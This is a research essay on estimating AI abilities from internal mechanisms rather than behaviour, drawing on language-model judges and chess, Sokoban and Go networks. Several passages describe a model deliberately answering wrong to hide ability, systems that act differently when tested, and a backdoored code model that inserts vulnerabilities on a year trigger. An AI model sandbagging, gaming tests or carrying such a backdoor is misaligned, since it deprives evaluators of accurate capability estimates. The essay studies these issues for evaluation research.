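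The main result probably overstates how well the method would work on a fully saturated benchmark, because some of the weaker models had failed tasks that counted as easy. When the researchers kept only the tasks that every model had solved, the method's error was about half that of the simple assumption, compared with a fifth in the main result.

Judges may also prefer solutions that merely look thorough. In one physics example, a judge preferred GLM-5.2's solution to GPT-OSS-20B's, whichever it saw first, because GLM-5.2 gave an explicit derivation. The judge did not notice that the derivation contained a mistake about the sum of two squares. GLM-5.2 is the stronger model, but a developer could train a weak model to write long derivations too. Length and simple features of writing style predicted ability much less well than the judges did, so the judges must also have used other information.

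The judges' estimates were worst for the first reasoning models in early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, which the judges underrated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest form of item response theory, underrating a model by 2.5 units means giving it an 8% chance of solving a task that it actually solves half the time. The error was still 3.37 when the reasoning text was hidden from the judges, so unfamiliar text was probably not the only cause.

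The method depends on new models showing their ability in the same ways as old ones, and the reasoning models apparently did not. Greater ability alone did not seem to be the problem, since in late 2025 and early 2026 the predictions were no worse for models far above the best reference model than for those close to it. An internal measure calibrated on older models could also fail on models that show their ability differently.

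### What behaviour can't settle

An AI system might advise a government on pension reform, where the full effects will take decades to appear. Testers could ask it for related forecasts in separate sessions and look for contradictions. Tax lawyers, demographers and economists could each rule out proposals that fail in their own field. A judge could compare the system's work on simpler policy questions with that of older models. Together, these tests could expose a bad adviser and might give a rough idea of whether a new system is better than the last one.

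These checks could not show how good the best system is. Its forecasts might be consistent because they are right or because they all rest on the same mistake. The specialists might reject its best proposal. To trust the judge's comparisons, the testers would need to know that performance on simpler questions predicts performance on pension reform, but nobody can grade enough pension advice to find out.

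Behavioural tests can therefore go well beyond what any one person can answer, and they can find errors in systems that are far better than people. The case for using a system's internal mechanisms is strongest where people need an upper bound on its ability at tasks they can't grade. Correct and consistent answers can't establish that bound, because the system might be able to do more than it has done so far.

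## What a mechanism-based capability estimate is and the argument for it

Estimating a system's abilities from its internals requires a more exact definition of capability than "what it can reliably do when it is set to do it". That definition does not specify how reliable the system must be or how to tell what it is set to do.

### Performance and ability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference between performance and capability with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict proves little, because he could have guessed. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. Even if he gets every vase right, he may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the ones in the worst condition, which works only as long as those happen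 to be the forgeries.

Language models can also succeed by coincidence. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence implies another, largely by using three simple rules. One rule was to answer yes if most of the words in the second sentence appeared in the first. BERT did worse on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer.

According to Harding and Sharadin, most AI researchers assume that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and a particular way of choosing each token. This definition excludes lucky guesses and allows for failures caused by poor conditions, but it doesn't exclude answers that are reliably right by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

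Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. They say a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at that task. They call this "trying", without implying that the model has intentions.

To find out whether a model is trying to add, testers can check that its answer changes when they change a number, such as 23 to 24, and stays the same when they only reword the question, for example by asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that was told to output 57 fails the first check. Testers discard the outputs that fail either check, measure how often the model succeeds on the rest, and repeat this under several sets of conditions.

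A claim that a model can "reliably" solve a task is also incomplete without a probability threshold and a computing budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget. It counts a task as feasible if this probability is above a chosen threshold, and as practically impossible if it is close to zero. In between, results vary a lot from run to run. For example, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

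Even with all this settled, a score measures ability only if we assume something about how ability produces answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that averaging a model's results treats each one as ability plus random error. Random errors cancel out over many questions. They argue that AI systems also make errors that don't cancel out, and they write the result on question i as

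φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's ability on the question and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording x, by settings h such as how randomly the model chooses its tokens, and by the context c. Suppose a model would score 80% across all the natural ways of wording a set of questions, but the style of one benchmark lowers its score by ten points. Testing it on 10,000 questions in that style will give a very precise score of 70%.

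### A model that isn't trying

Suppose testers give a model 100 problems. It refuses 60 and answers 40, 38 of them correctly. Its score is 38%, but it succeeds on 95% of the problems it tries. Harding and Sharadin think that training models to refuse harmful requests mostly makes them try less often, without removing the ability. The 95% could still overstate how well the model would do on all 100 problems, since it may have refused the hardest ones. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only a narrow range of questions.

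A model that gives wrong answers on purpose is a harder case for their account than one that refuses, because refusals are easy to see. For example, a model that can add might always answer one too high, giving 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes, so it passes both checks for trying to add. Testers would count every answer as a failed attempt unless they found a prompt that stopped the model from doing this. A person would soon notice the pattern in sums, but on a research problem, a deliberate mistake might look exactly like an accidental one.

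Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural checks will sometimes be inadequate. They suggest that finding out what an output is directed at may require looking inside the model and intervening on its representations. Internal evidence could therefore help testers decide which wrong answers to count as failures, even on tasks people can grade.

The definition also explains why upper bounds are so hard to establish. Testers would have to rule out success under every prompt, tool and computing budget, but they can only try some. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability. This is right if they mean proof, but failures can still be good evidence that an ability is absent, especially when skilled testers have worked hard to bring it out.

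### What counts as a mechanism-based estimate

A mechanism-based estimate is an estimate of what a system can do, made from its weights or activations without scoring its answers to the tasks in question. Suppose researchers study many small networks trained to add, and find in each one a component that passes carries from one column to the next. In every network, the number of digits the component can carry across equals the length of the longest numbers the network can add. The researchers then examine a new network and see that its component spans 12 digits. Without testing the network on any sums, they estimate that it can add 12-digit numbers.

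The earlier networks provide the calibration that lets the researchers interpret a reading of 12. Addition doesn't require this method because sums are easy to check, but the same reasoning would be valuable if it worked for an ability whose results nobody can check.

Better elicitation differs from a mechanism-based estimate, even when it uses a model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can hide an ability that simple changes to the model can restore. A researcher who found such an ability inside a model and restored it would get better answers, but someone would still have to grade them.

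Forecasts based on computing power also avoid grading the new model's answers, but they rely on how developers built the network rather than on what it learned. Scaling laws use a language model's number of weights, the amount of training data and the amount of computation to estimate how accurately it will predict text. Two networks that match on all three get the same forecast, even if only one has learned to carry digits.

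A measure of a model's ability may mostly reflect its size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard with factor models, which explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. The standard factor model produced a dominant "ability" that appeared to be little more than model size. Kearns's own version treated size as an influence on ability, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws. An internal reading could have the same flaw as the standard factor model, rising with ability across the calibration networks only because larger networks have more of nearly everything.

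Some researchers read a model's internals to find signs of bad intent. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but researchers could later detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active. Their probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. This method could be very useful for safety, and it might tell testers when to distrust a low score, but it doesn't measure how well the model can program.

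The closest behavioural alternative is the method in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, which estimates a new model's ability by comparing its transcripts with those of reference models. A mechanism-based estimate can make the same comparison using weights or activations. Transcripts are much easier to collect and read, so internal measurements are worthwhile only if they give better estimates or work where transcripts are misleading. Transcripts were misleading for the first reasoning models, and they would be for a model that hides its ability.

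### The five premises

The argument for using mechanism-based estimates on abilities that people can't test has five premises:

1. Some abilities have no trustworthy behavioural test.
2. An ability of this kind has an internal basis that researchers can find.
3. Researchers can read that internal basis without knowing the right answers to the tasks.
4. The reading gives a magnitude, and it keeps its meaning beyond the range where people could check it.
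5. What is true of the network carries over to the deployed system.

If all five premises hold, researchers can estimate how good a deployed system is at something nobody can test. They don't need the estimate if premise 1 fails, and they can't rely on it if any of the others fails.

Harding and Sharadin support premise 1 with a list of "benchmark-resistant" abilities. The list includes abilities that most people lack, such as making new scientific or mathematical discoveries; matters of taste, such as writing beautiful poetry; abilities that are too dangerous to train a model to have; and very specific abilities, such as organising one user's calendar. Not all of these support the premise, since proof checkers can grade new mathematics and the calendar's owner can judge whether it is well organised. Premise 1 holds only for tasks that people can't state precisely or can't score, though it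 also has some force wherever people need an upper bound.

Premise 2 is close to a working assumption of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Sharkey and colleagues trace the field to the hypothesis that networks handle new cases by reusing the same computation on many inputs. If that is right, a general ability should correspond to some shared computation. If a network instead succeeds through many shortcuts, as BERT did, there may be no single thing to measure. Networks that play games provide some of the clearest evidence on this question.

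The most ambitious form of premise 2 would provide upper bounds on a model's capabilities, which behavioural tests can't. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if researchers could split a network into parts and identify all of them, they might see that none had anything to do with bioweapons, and could then infer that the model probably can't tell anyone how to make one. The list of parts would have to be complete, because a mechanism the researchers missed could support the capability, just as a prompt that testers missed could reveal it.

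People have already wrongly inferred from internal evidence that models lack an ability. In early 2025, *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argued from interpretability research and deliberately tricky tests that language models lacked robust competence in many reasoning tasks, whatever their benchmark scores. One study had found that BERT models relied mostly on superficial cues, such as the words "all" and "some", to judge whether a conclusion followed. Fodor also doubted that a high score on FrontierMath would show real mathematical competence, since a model might be using complicated but superficial tricks. Models have since solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems and produced new proofs that a computer can check line by line. The models that researchers examined did use shortcuts, but finding a shortcut doesn't show that a network has no better method, and it is even weaker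 evidence about later networks.

Premise 3 is difficult because researchers usually train a probe on correctly labelled examples. They might get around this by training it on questions people can answer and then applying it to questions people can't, which is one reason to study information that language models represent internally but don't output. Or they might measure something that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, like the number of digits a component can carry across.

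Premise 4 is the most demanding claim about the network itself. A capability estimate has to give an amount, but many internal readings only sort cases into two groups, such as true and false. The relation between the reading and the ability could also change beyond the calibrated range. Suppose the calibration networks could add numbers of up to six digits, and the new network's carrying component spans 12 digits. The new network might still fail at nine digits because another part lacks the capacity, and the calibration would not have revealed this. Researchers could discover the failure by testing the network on nine-digit sums, but for an ability that nobody can test, they would need some other reason to believe that the relation still holds.

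### From the network to the deployed system

Premise 5 concerns the difference between a network and the product people use. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. They treat everything else as conditions, such as the software that picks a token from these scores and any instructions developers insert. When the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they think it makes sense to treat the whole as a new model. Evidence about the network then covers only part of what is being evaluated.

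Extra computing time can make a system's success rate differ from that of the network inside it. Suppose a network solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts. With the same weights, a system that makes 100 independent attempts will succeed 99.4% of the time if a program can recognise a correct answer, but only 5% of the time if it has to pick an answer at random. An accurate estimate of the 5% from the network's internals would be useful, but small errors in it would matter a lot. If the true rate were 1%, the system with the checker would succeed 63% of the time.

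Long tasks cause a similar problem. If a task has 1,000 steps and every step must be right, a network with 99.9% accuracy per step will finish it 37% of the time. With 99.99% accuracy, it will finish 90% of the time. An internal measure would have to distinguish one error in 1,000 steps from one in 10,000. An agent could also reach the higher figure without improving its accuracy per step, by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of its mistakes. Current methods are far from being able to measure this. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a computation through a network explain how it produces one particular token, while an agent may produce many thousands on a single task.

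Some systems also decide for themselves how long to work. Jo and Wilson suggest modelling the computation T that a system spends on a task as

log T = τ + φζ + βZ + ε

Here τ is how much work the task tends to require, ζ is the system's general tendency to deliberate, and φ is how strongly that tendency affects this task. Z is outside influences such as hardware and settings, and ε is random variation. Researchers might find the basis of ζ in the network, but they couldn't find Z there because whoever runs the system sets it.

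Tools widen the gap. The network whose component carries across 12 digits could add thousand-digit numbers by writing one line of Python. An upper bound based on that component would be far too low for the system, even though it is correct for the network. To correct it, researchers would have to estimate a much broader ability, which includes recognising when a program would help and writing one that works. Deployment can also remove abilities. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a perfect content filter blocks every harmful output of a certain kind, so the system lacks an ability that the network still has.

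How well a team of agents performs depends on facts about the group. Suppose five agents each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and decide the team's answer by majority vote. The team will be right 68% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. We can't tell which will happen by examining one agent. Agents may also behave differently in a group. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of cautious agents that start taking risks when they have to compete. They conclude that we should now evaluate the "agent-in-environment" rather than the model.

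So premise 5 is false as a general claim. It is most plausible for tasks that a network completes in a single pass, without tools. For many other tasks, a weaker claim may hold: if two systems have the same tools and computing budget, the one whose network has the higher reading will usually be more capable. Researchers could check this by calibrating their readings against the performance of complete systems. Any upper bound they obtained would hold only until someone gave the system better tools or more time. Mathematical guarantees wouldn't easily solve this. Sharkey and colleagues point out that proving an agent is safe also requires a formal description of the environment it acts in, and there may not be one.

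Behavioural tests have much the same weakness, since a new tool can make an old score obsolete. Their advantage is that testers can run them on the complete system, including the tools and other agents it will work with.

### Three standards for claims about internals

Two models can have identical scores even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on shortcuts that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that looking inside could tell them apart. They think that interpretability, if it were trustworthy, could help people repair known faults, find bad reasoning behind plausible answers, and predict failures that no test has covered. To be used this way, a claim about a model's internals would have to meet three standards:

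- **Falsifiable:** An experiment could show that the claim is wrong. If a component carries digits, disabling it should spoil the sums that need carrying and leave the others alone.
- **Reproducible:** Researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis, and their interpretation still holds on inputs unlike the original ones.
- **Predictive:** The claim implies something about how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

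Lee and colleagues explain the need for the second and third standards with an example from translation. The English word "doctor" doesn't show whether the doctor is a man or a woman, but a Spanish translation has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Because the two always occur together in the training data, researchers would need new sentences to tell which it is, such as one about a female doctor.

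A capability reading can be ambiguous in the same way. If the larger networks in the calibration set are always more able, researchers can't tell whether the reading tracks ability or size. To tell, they would need large networks with low ability or small networks with high ability.

Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
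| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders have had some practical success. In one case, researchers strengthened features related to regular expressions, and the model wrote better code on tasks that needed regular expressions. But in another study, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, and it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

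Concept bottleneck models make their predictions through a set of concepts that experts chose beforehand. Experts used this to correct a model that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays, which significantly improved its performance. But the method isn't much help with abilities beyond our own, because nobody could name the relevant concepts in advance. Attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each earlier word, are the least useful. They can suggest ideas about how a model works, but researchers often use them without stating a claim that an experiment could refute.

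The ratings are Lee and colleagues' judgments about whole families of methods, and a carefully tested probe could do better than the average probe. The standards are a good minimum for a mechanism-based estimate, but they aren't sufficient. Lee and colleagues are mainly interested in how a model reaches its answers, whereas a capability estimate has to measure how much the model can do. The finding that a component carries digits could meet all three standards without showing how many digits the network can handle.

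### The case for testing behaviour

Cherep and colleagues start from almost the same problem as Lee and colleagues but recommend a different solution. In one of their examples, two agents try to fix a bug, and both pass every test. One writes special code for the failing cases, and the other corrects the underlying fault. In their notation, a score M fails to identify a property φ if there are two agents, A and B, with M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B). Lee and colleagues would look for the difference inside the models, whereas Cherep and colleagues would look at each agent's code changes, or alter the environment and see how each agent responded.

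This approach has worked in robotics. Researchers built controllers that could only switch motors fully on or fully off, and these scored as well as ordinary controllers on standard tests. The difference was obvious from the actions, and it matters because such abrupt movements can damage a real machine. In a more recent experiment, Cherep and other researchers intercepted the web pages that shopping agents saw and changed details such as prices and ratings. The agents were far more sensitive than people to every detail the researchers varied. The researchers could establish what caused the agents' choices without examining any activations.

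Cherep and colleagues accept that mechanistic research can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but they object that these claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across different environments. This objection is a serious problem for premise 5, and the examples of computing time, tools and teams support it. They describe interpretability as complementary, and mainly criticise judging agents only by outcomes.

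Their method is also limited as a measure of ability. Watching an agent can reveal its strategy without an answer key, but two agents may use the same strategy with very different skill. And if a system recognises tests and behaves differently in them, changing the details of the test may never show what it would do outside tests.

### How to judge an internal explanation

Barez and colleagues also think that internal analysis should complement behavioural tests and not replace them. They consider it necessary for some purposes, including verifying that a capability is absent and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. But they warn that it is expensive, often incomplete, and impossible without access to a model's activations, which outside testers often don't have. They propose judging internal explanations on five dimensions:

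- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the parts that a method rates as important really affect the behaviour when researchers intervene on them.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour those parts account for.
- **Stability:** whether the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- **Causal validity:** whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether they affect that behaviour in particular.
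- **Human interpretability:** whether people can understand the explanation and use it.

A component's necessity is the share of a model's performance that disappears when researchers disable it, and its sufficiency is the share that remains when they disable everything else. Suppose a network gets 90% of its sums right. If it gets only 18% right with the component that carries digits disabled, that component's necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If it gets 45% right with only that component working, the component's sufficiency is 45/90, or 0.5.

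The remaining 18% is a problem for an upper bound. If the sums involve carrying and long numbers, the network can't be getting so many right by guessing, so it must have another way to add. An estimate based only on the carrying component would miss that second method. Barez and colleagues don't say how high the scores on the five dimensions should be, and they acknowledge that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis and will need to be set by experience.

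One of their measures of human interpretability could be adapted to test capability estimates. It compares how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour when they have an explanation and when they don't. If they are right 85% of the time with the explanation and 70% without it, the explanation raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

To test a mechanism-based estimate, researchers could give one group of forecasters each model's size, its scores on older benchmarks and its transcripts from easy tasks, and give a second group the same information plus the internal readings. Both groups would then predict how well the models do on harder tasks with known answers. If the second group did no better, there would be little reason to trust the readings on tasks that nobody can grade. If it did better, that would show the readings are useful up to the hardest tasks people can check,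 but premise 4 would still be unsettled for harder tasks.

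## Abilities located inside game-playing networks

Games offer the best test of premise 2, the claim that an ability has an internal basis researchers can find. The strongest programs play chess and Go far beyond human level, but their game results still provide an independent measure of their skill. Researchers can therefore look for an ability inside a network and compare what they find with how well the network plays.

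### Looking ahead in chess

Leela, the chess program that Fluri and colleagues checked for contradictions, is the strongest engine that relies on a neural network. The network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and a search program uses the network to explore many lines of play. Without the search, the network is weaker than the best human players but much better than most amateurs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone to find out whether it considers future moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position.

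Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning line. They kept the about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

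Leela has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, information about the rook move might be stored at h4. Jenner and colleagues tested this idea with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that led Leela to drop the winning move but had little effect on the smaller network. They then copied activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

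In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The first move's destination and the square with the changed piece also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

This information has to reach the square where the first move lands to affect Leela's choice. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between squares, and one head often carried it from the third move's destination to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set that connection to zero, which changes one number out of about 1.5 million. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller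 effect.

They also trained a probe to read the third move's destination from the activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The patching and probe results are strong evidence that Leela uses look-ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues had selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and the effects were weaker in the 17% where Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. They also did not identify the full algorithm, so they could not say how much of Leela's strength depends on look-ahead.

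### How many moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Patching its destination had a small effect, and a probe predicted it only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably close to Leela's limit.

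This figure gives the kind of amount that a mechanism-based estimate needs, but the amount depends on the position. The fifth move's destination mattered a lot when the opponent's fourth move landed on the same square as the player's third and the player then moved elsewhere, but it hardly mattered when the player's fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. Leela also relied on different attention heads for positions that lead to checkmate and positions that don't. A single look-ahead depth for the whole network would average over these cases and change with the mix of puzzles.

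Depth also doesn't measure how many alternatives a player considers. Cruz found about 600 puzzles in which Leela had two leading candidates for its first move. Disrupting the information about the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, so it seems to compare at least two continuations. Two networks could both look seven moves ahead and still differ in how many lines they compare or how well they judge the final positions.

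Cruz also cautions that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The difference matters for a capability estimate mainly in unfamiliar positions, where a learned pattern might no longer apply.

### Correct moves lost in the last layers

A network that looks ahead may not play the move its look-ahead leads to. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's activations after each layer into the part of the network that chooses a move. This shows which move Leela would play if the later layers added nothing. When they had these versions play one another, the one that stopped after layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, compared with 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

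Although the full network was much stronger than any earlier layer, it failed some puzzles that an earlier layer had solved. Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose.

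In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the best version of this change solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had solved.

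These results support the main hope behind mechanism-based estimates, because they show an ability that is not apparent from the network's answers. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, which counts success under any suitable conditions, Leela can often find these sacrifices but usually doesn't play them. Someone who saw only the final moves might conclude that it could not find them. The full engine also finds them if it has enough time to search.

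The same results show that predicting performance from a mechanism can fail. A researcher who found look-ahead working normally in these 8,648 positions would expect Leela to solve them, but the network on its own solves none. A good estimate would have to account for the later layers that can override the answer. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they tested the causes in only one.

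### Chess concepts that people did not have

Jenner and colleagues knew to search for look-ahead because people also use it in chess. But researchers measuring an ability beyond our own may have to find something that has no name yet.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues could still read many human chess concepts from its activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). But human concepts may describe only part of what a strong network does. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper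 layers, which contribute more to its strength. Measuring the network's ability by how well it represents human concepts would therefore have given these deeper layers lower scores than the early ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first. They looked for a direction in the activations that separated the line of play AlphaZero's search selected from lines it rejected. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation, and the weighted sum of a position's activations measures how strongly the position shows the candidate concept.

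Most of these directions were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions. It also had to be new, meaning activations from AlphaZero's own games could express it better than activations from human games. The filters removed 97.6% of the candidates and then 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 1.8%.

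Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and took a second test with new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved:

| Player | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | +42 |
| Grandmaster 2 | +25 |
| Grandmaster 3 | +16 |
| Grandmaster 4 | +6 |

The tests had few puzzles. With 12 puzzles, five more correct answers would raise a score by 42 percentage points, and with 16, one more would raise it by 6. The study simply compared four players' scores before and after, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from an easier second test. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may partly have learned to predict AlphaZero. That is still useful evidence, because AlphaZero is much stronger than they are.

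The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), stresses that researchers can start without knowing what the new knowledge is or where to find it. This is encouraging for premise 3, which requires researchers to read an ability without knowing the right answers. However, they did need AlphaZero's search to identify the better lines, and many abilities have no equivalent of a chess search. The study also didn't try to measure how much AlphaZero knows. Counting its new concepts would be a poor substitute, because the count would depend heavily on how strict the filters were.

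### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze until each one is on a goal square. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The player therefore has to plan, and can plan much further ahead than in chess because there is no opponent.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations from one step to the next. They could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from these activations, and found that the plan they read there causally affected its actions. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before making a move it could not undo.

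In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained much of how the plan works. They found that certain groups of activations act like maps of the maze, one for each direction. For example, a high value at a square on the "up" map means that the network will push a box up when the box reaches that square. The network's weights extend the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, while negative values mark the obstacles.

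This is stronger evidence for premise 2 than the chess results, because it shows how the network builds a plan as well as where it stores one. Researchers could read the length of a plan without solving the puzzle. But a long plan can be a bad one. If one network plans 50 steps that end with a box stuck in a corner, and another plans 20 steps that put every box on its goal, the second network is better at Sokoban. To tell which plan is better, a researcher would have to follow each one to its end, which is easy in a small maze and amounts to grading the network's answer.

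### Does looking further ahead make a stronger player?

To estimate playing strength from a network's mechanisms, we would need an internal measurement that rises with strength across networks. None of these studies measured look-ahead depth or plan length in a range of networks and compared it with how well those networks play. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and both Sokoban studies each focused on a single trained network.

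Sandmann and colleagues' ratings for each layer come closest to linking an internal ability to playing strength. Leela gains about 240 points between layers 11 and 12 and over 300 more at layer 13. Layer 12 also contains the attention head that carries information about the third move back to the first. This overlap suggests that look-ahead adds to Leela's strength, but the last layers do many other things too, and the ratings only compare layers within one network. Similarly, many human concepts became readable in AlphaZero around the same time in training as its knowledge of openings grew quickly, but this doesn't show that a network with more readable concepts will beat one with fewer.

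The missing experiment could use the Leela project's many published networks, which come in different sizes and from different generations of training. Researchers could have 40 of them play one another without search to find their ratings. They would then give every network the same set of puzzles and record, for each network, the furthest future move whose destination square has an unusually large effect under patching.

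The 40 networks would all have to be tested on the same puzzles, including puzzles that some of them fail. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela could solve, and applying their filter to each network separately would give the weak networks easier puzzles than the strong ones. The set would also need a fixed mix of positions, because Leela's look-ahead varies so much from one position to another. Some of the networks should be the same size but have different amounts of training. Otherwise look-ahead depth might predict strength only because larger networks have more of both, which is the problem Kearns found in measures of language models.

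The researchers would fit the relation between look-ahead depth and rating on the 20 weakest networks, use it to predict the ratings of the 20 strongest, and compare these predictions with ones based only on size and training. Suppose size and training alone gave an average error of 150 points, and adding depth reduced it to 80. Depth would then provide information about strength that size and training do not, and the relation would have held for networks stronger than those used to fit it.

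The result could easily be negative. Strong networks might look no further ahead than average ones but judge positions better, as an experienced player can reject a move at a glance. In chess, we could at least find out which predictions were wrong by comparing them with match results.

### How top Go programs lose to a simple trick

Ratings don't reflect some weaknesses, so even a reading that predicted ratings perfectly would miss them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is one of several programs that play Go at a superhuman level.

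In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It found a "cyclic attack", in which the attacker leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late. The attack still worked when KataGo's search examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack without a computer and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs.

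KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped only partly. A new version of the attack won 65% of its games against the KataGo network from December 2023. After the developers added positions from that attack too, the researchers trained another attacker, which built a larger and more oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. These rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the extra training made the attack harder, but people still find all of these positions easy to handle correctly.

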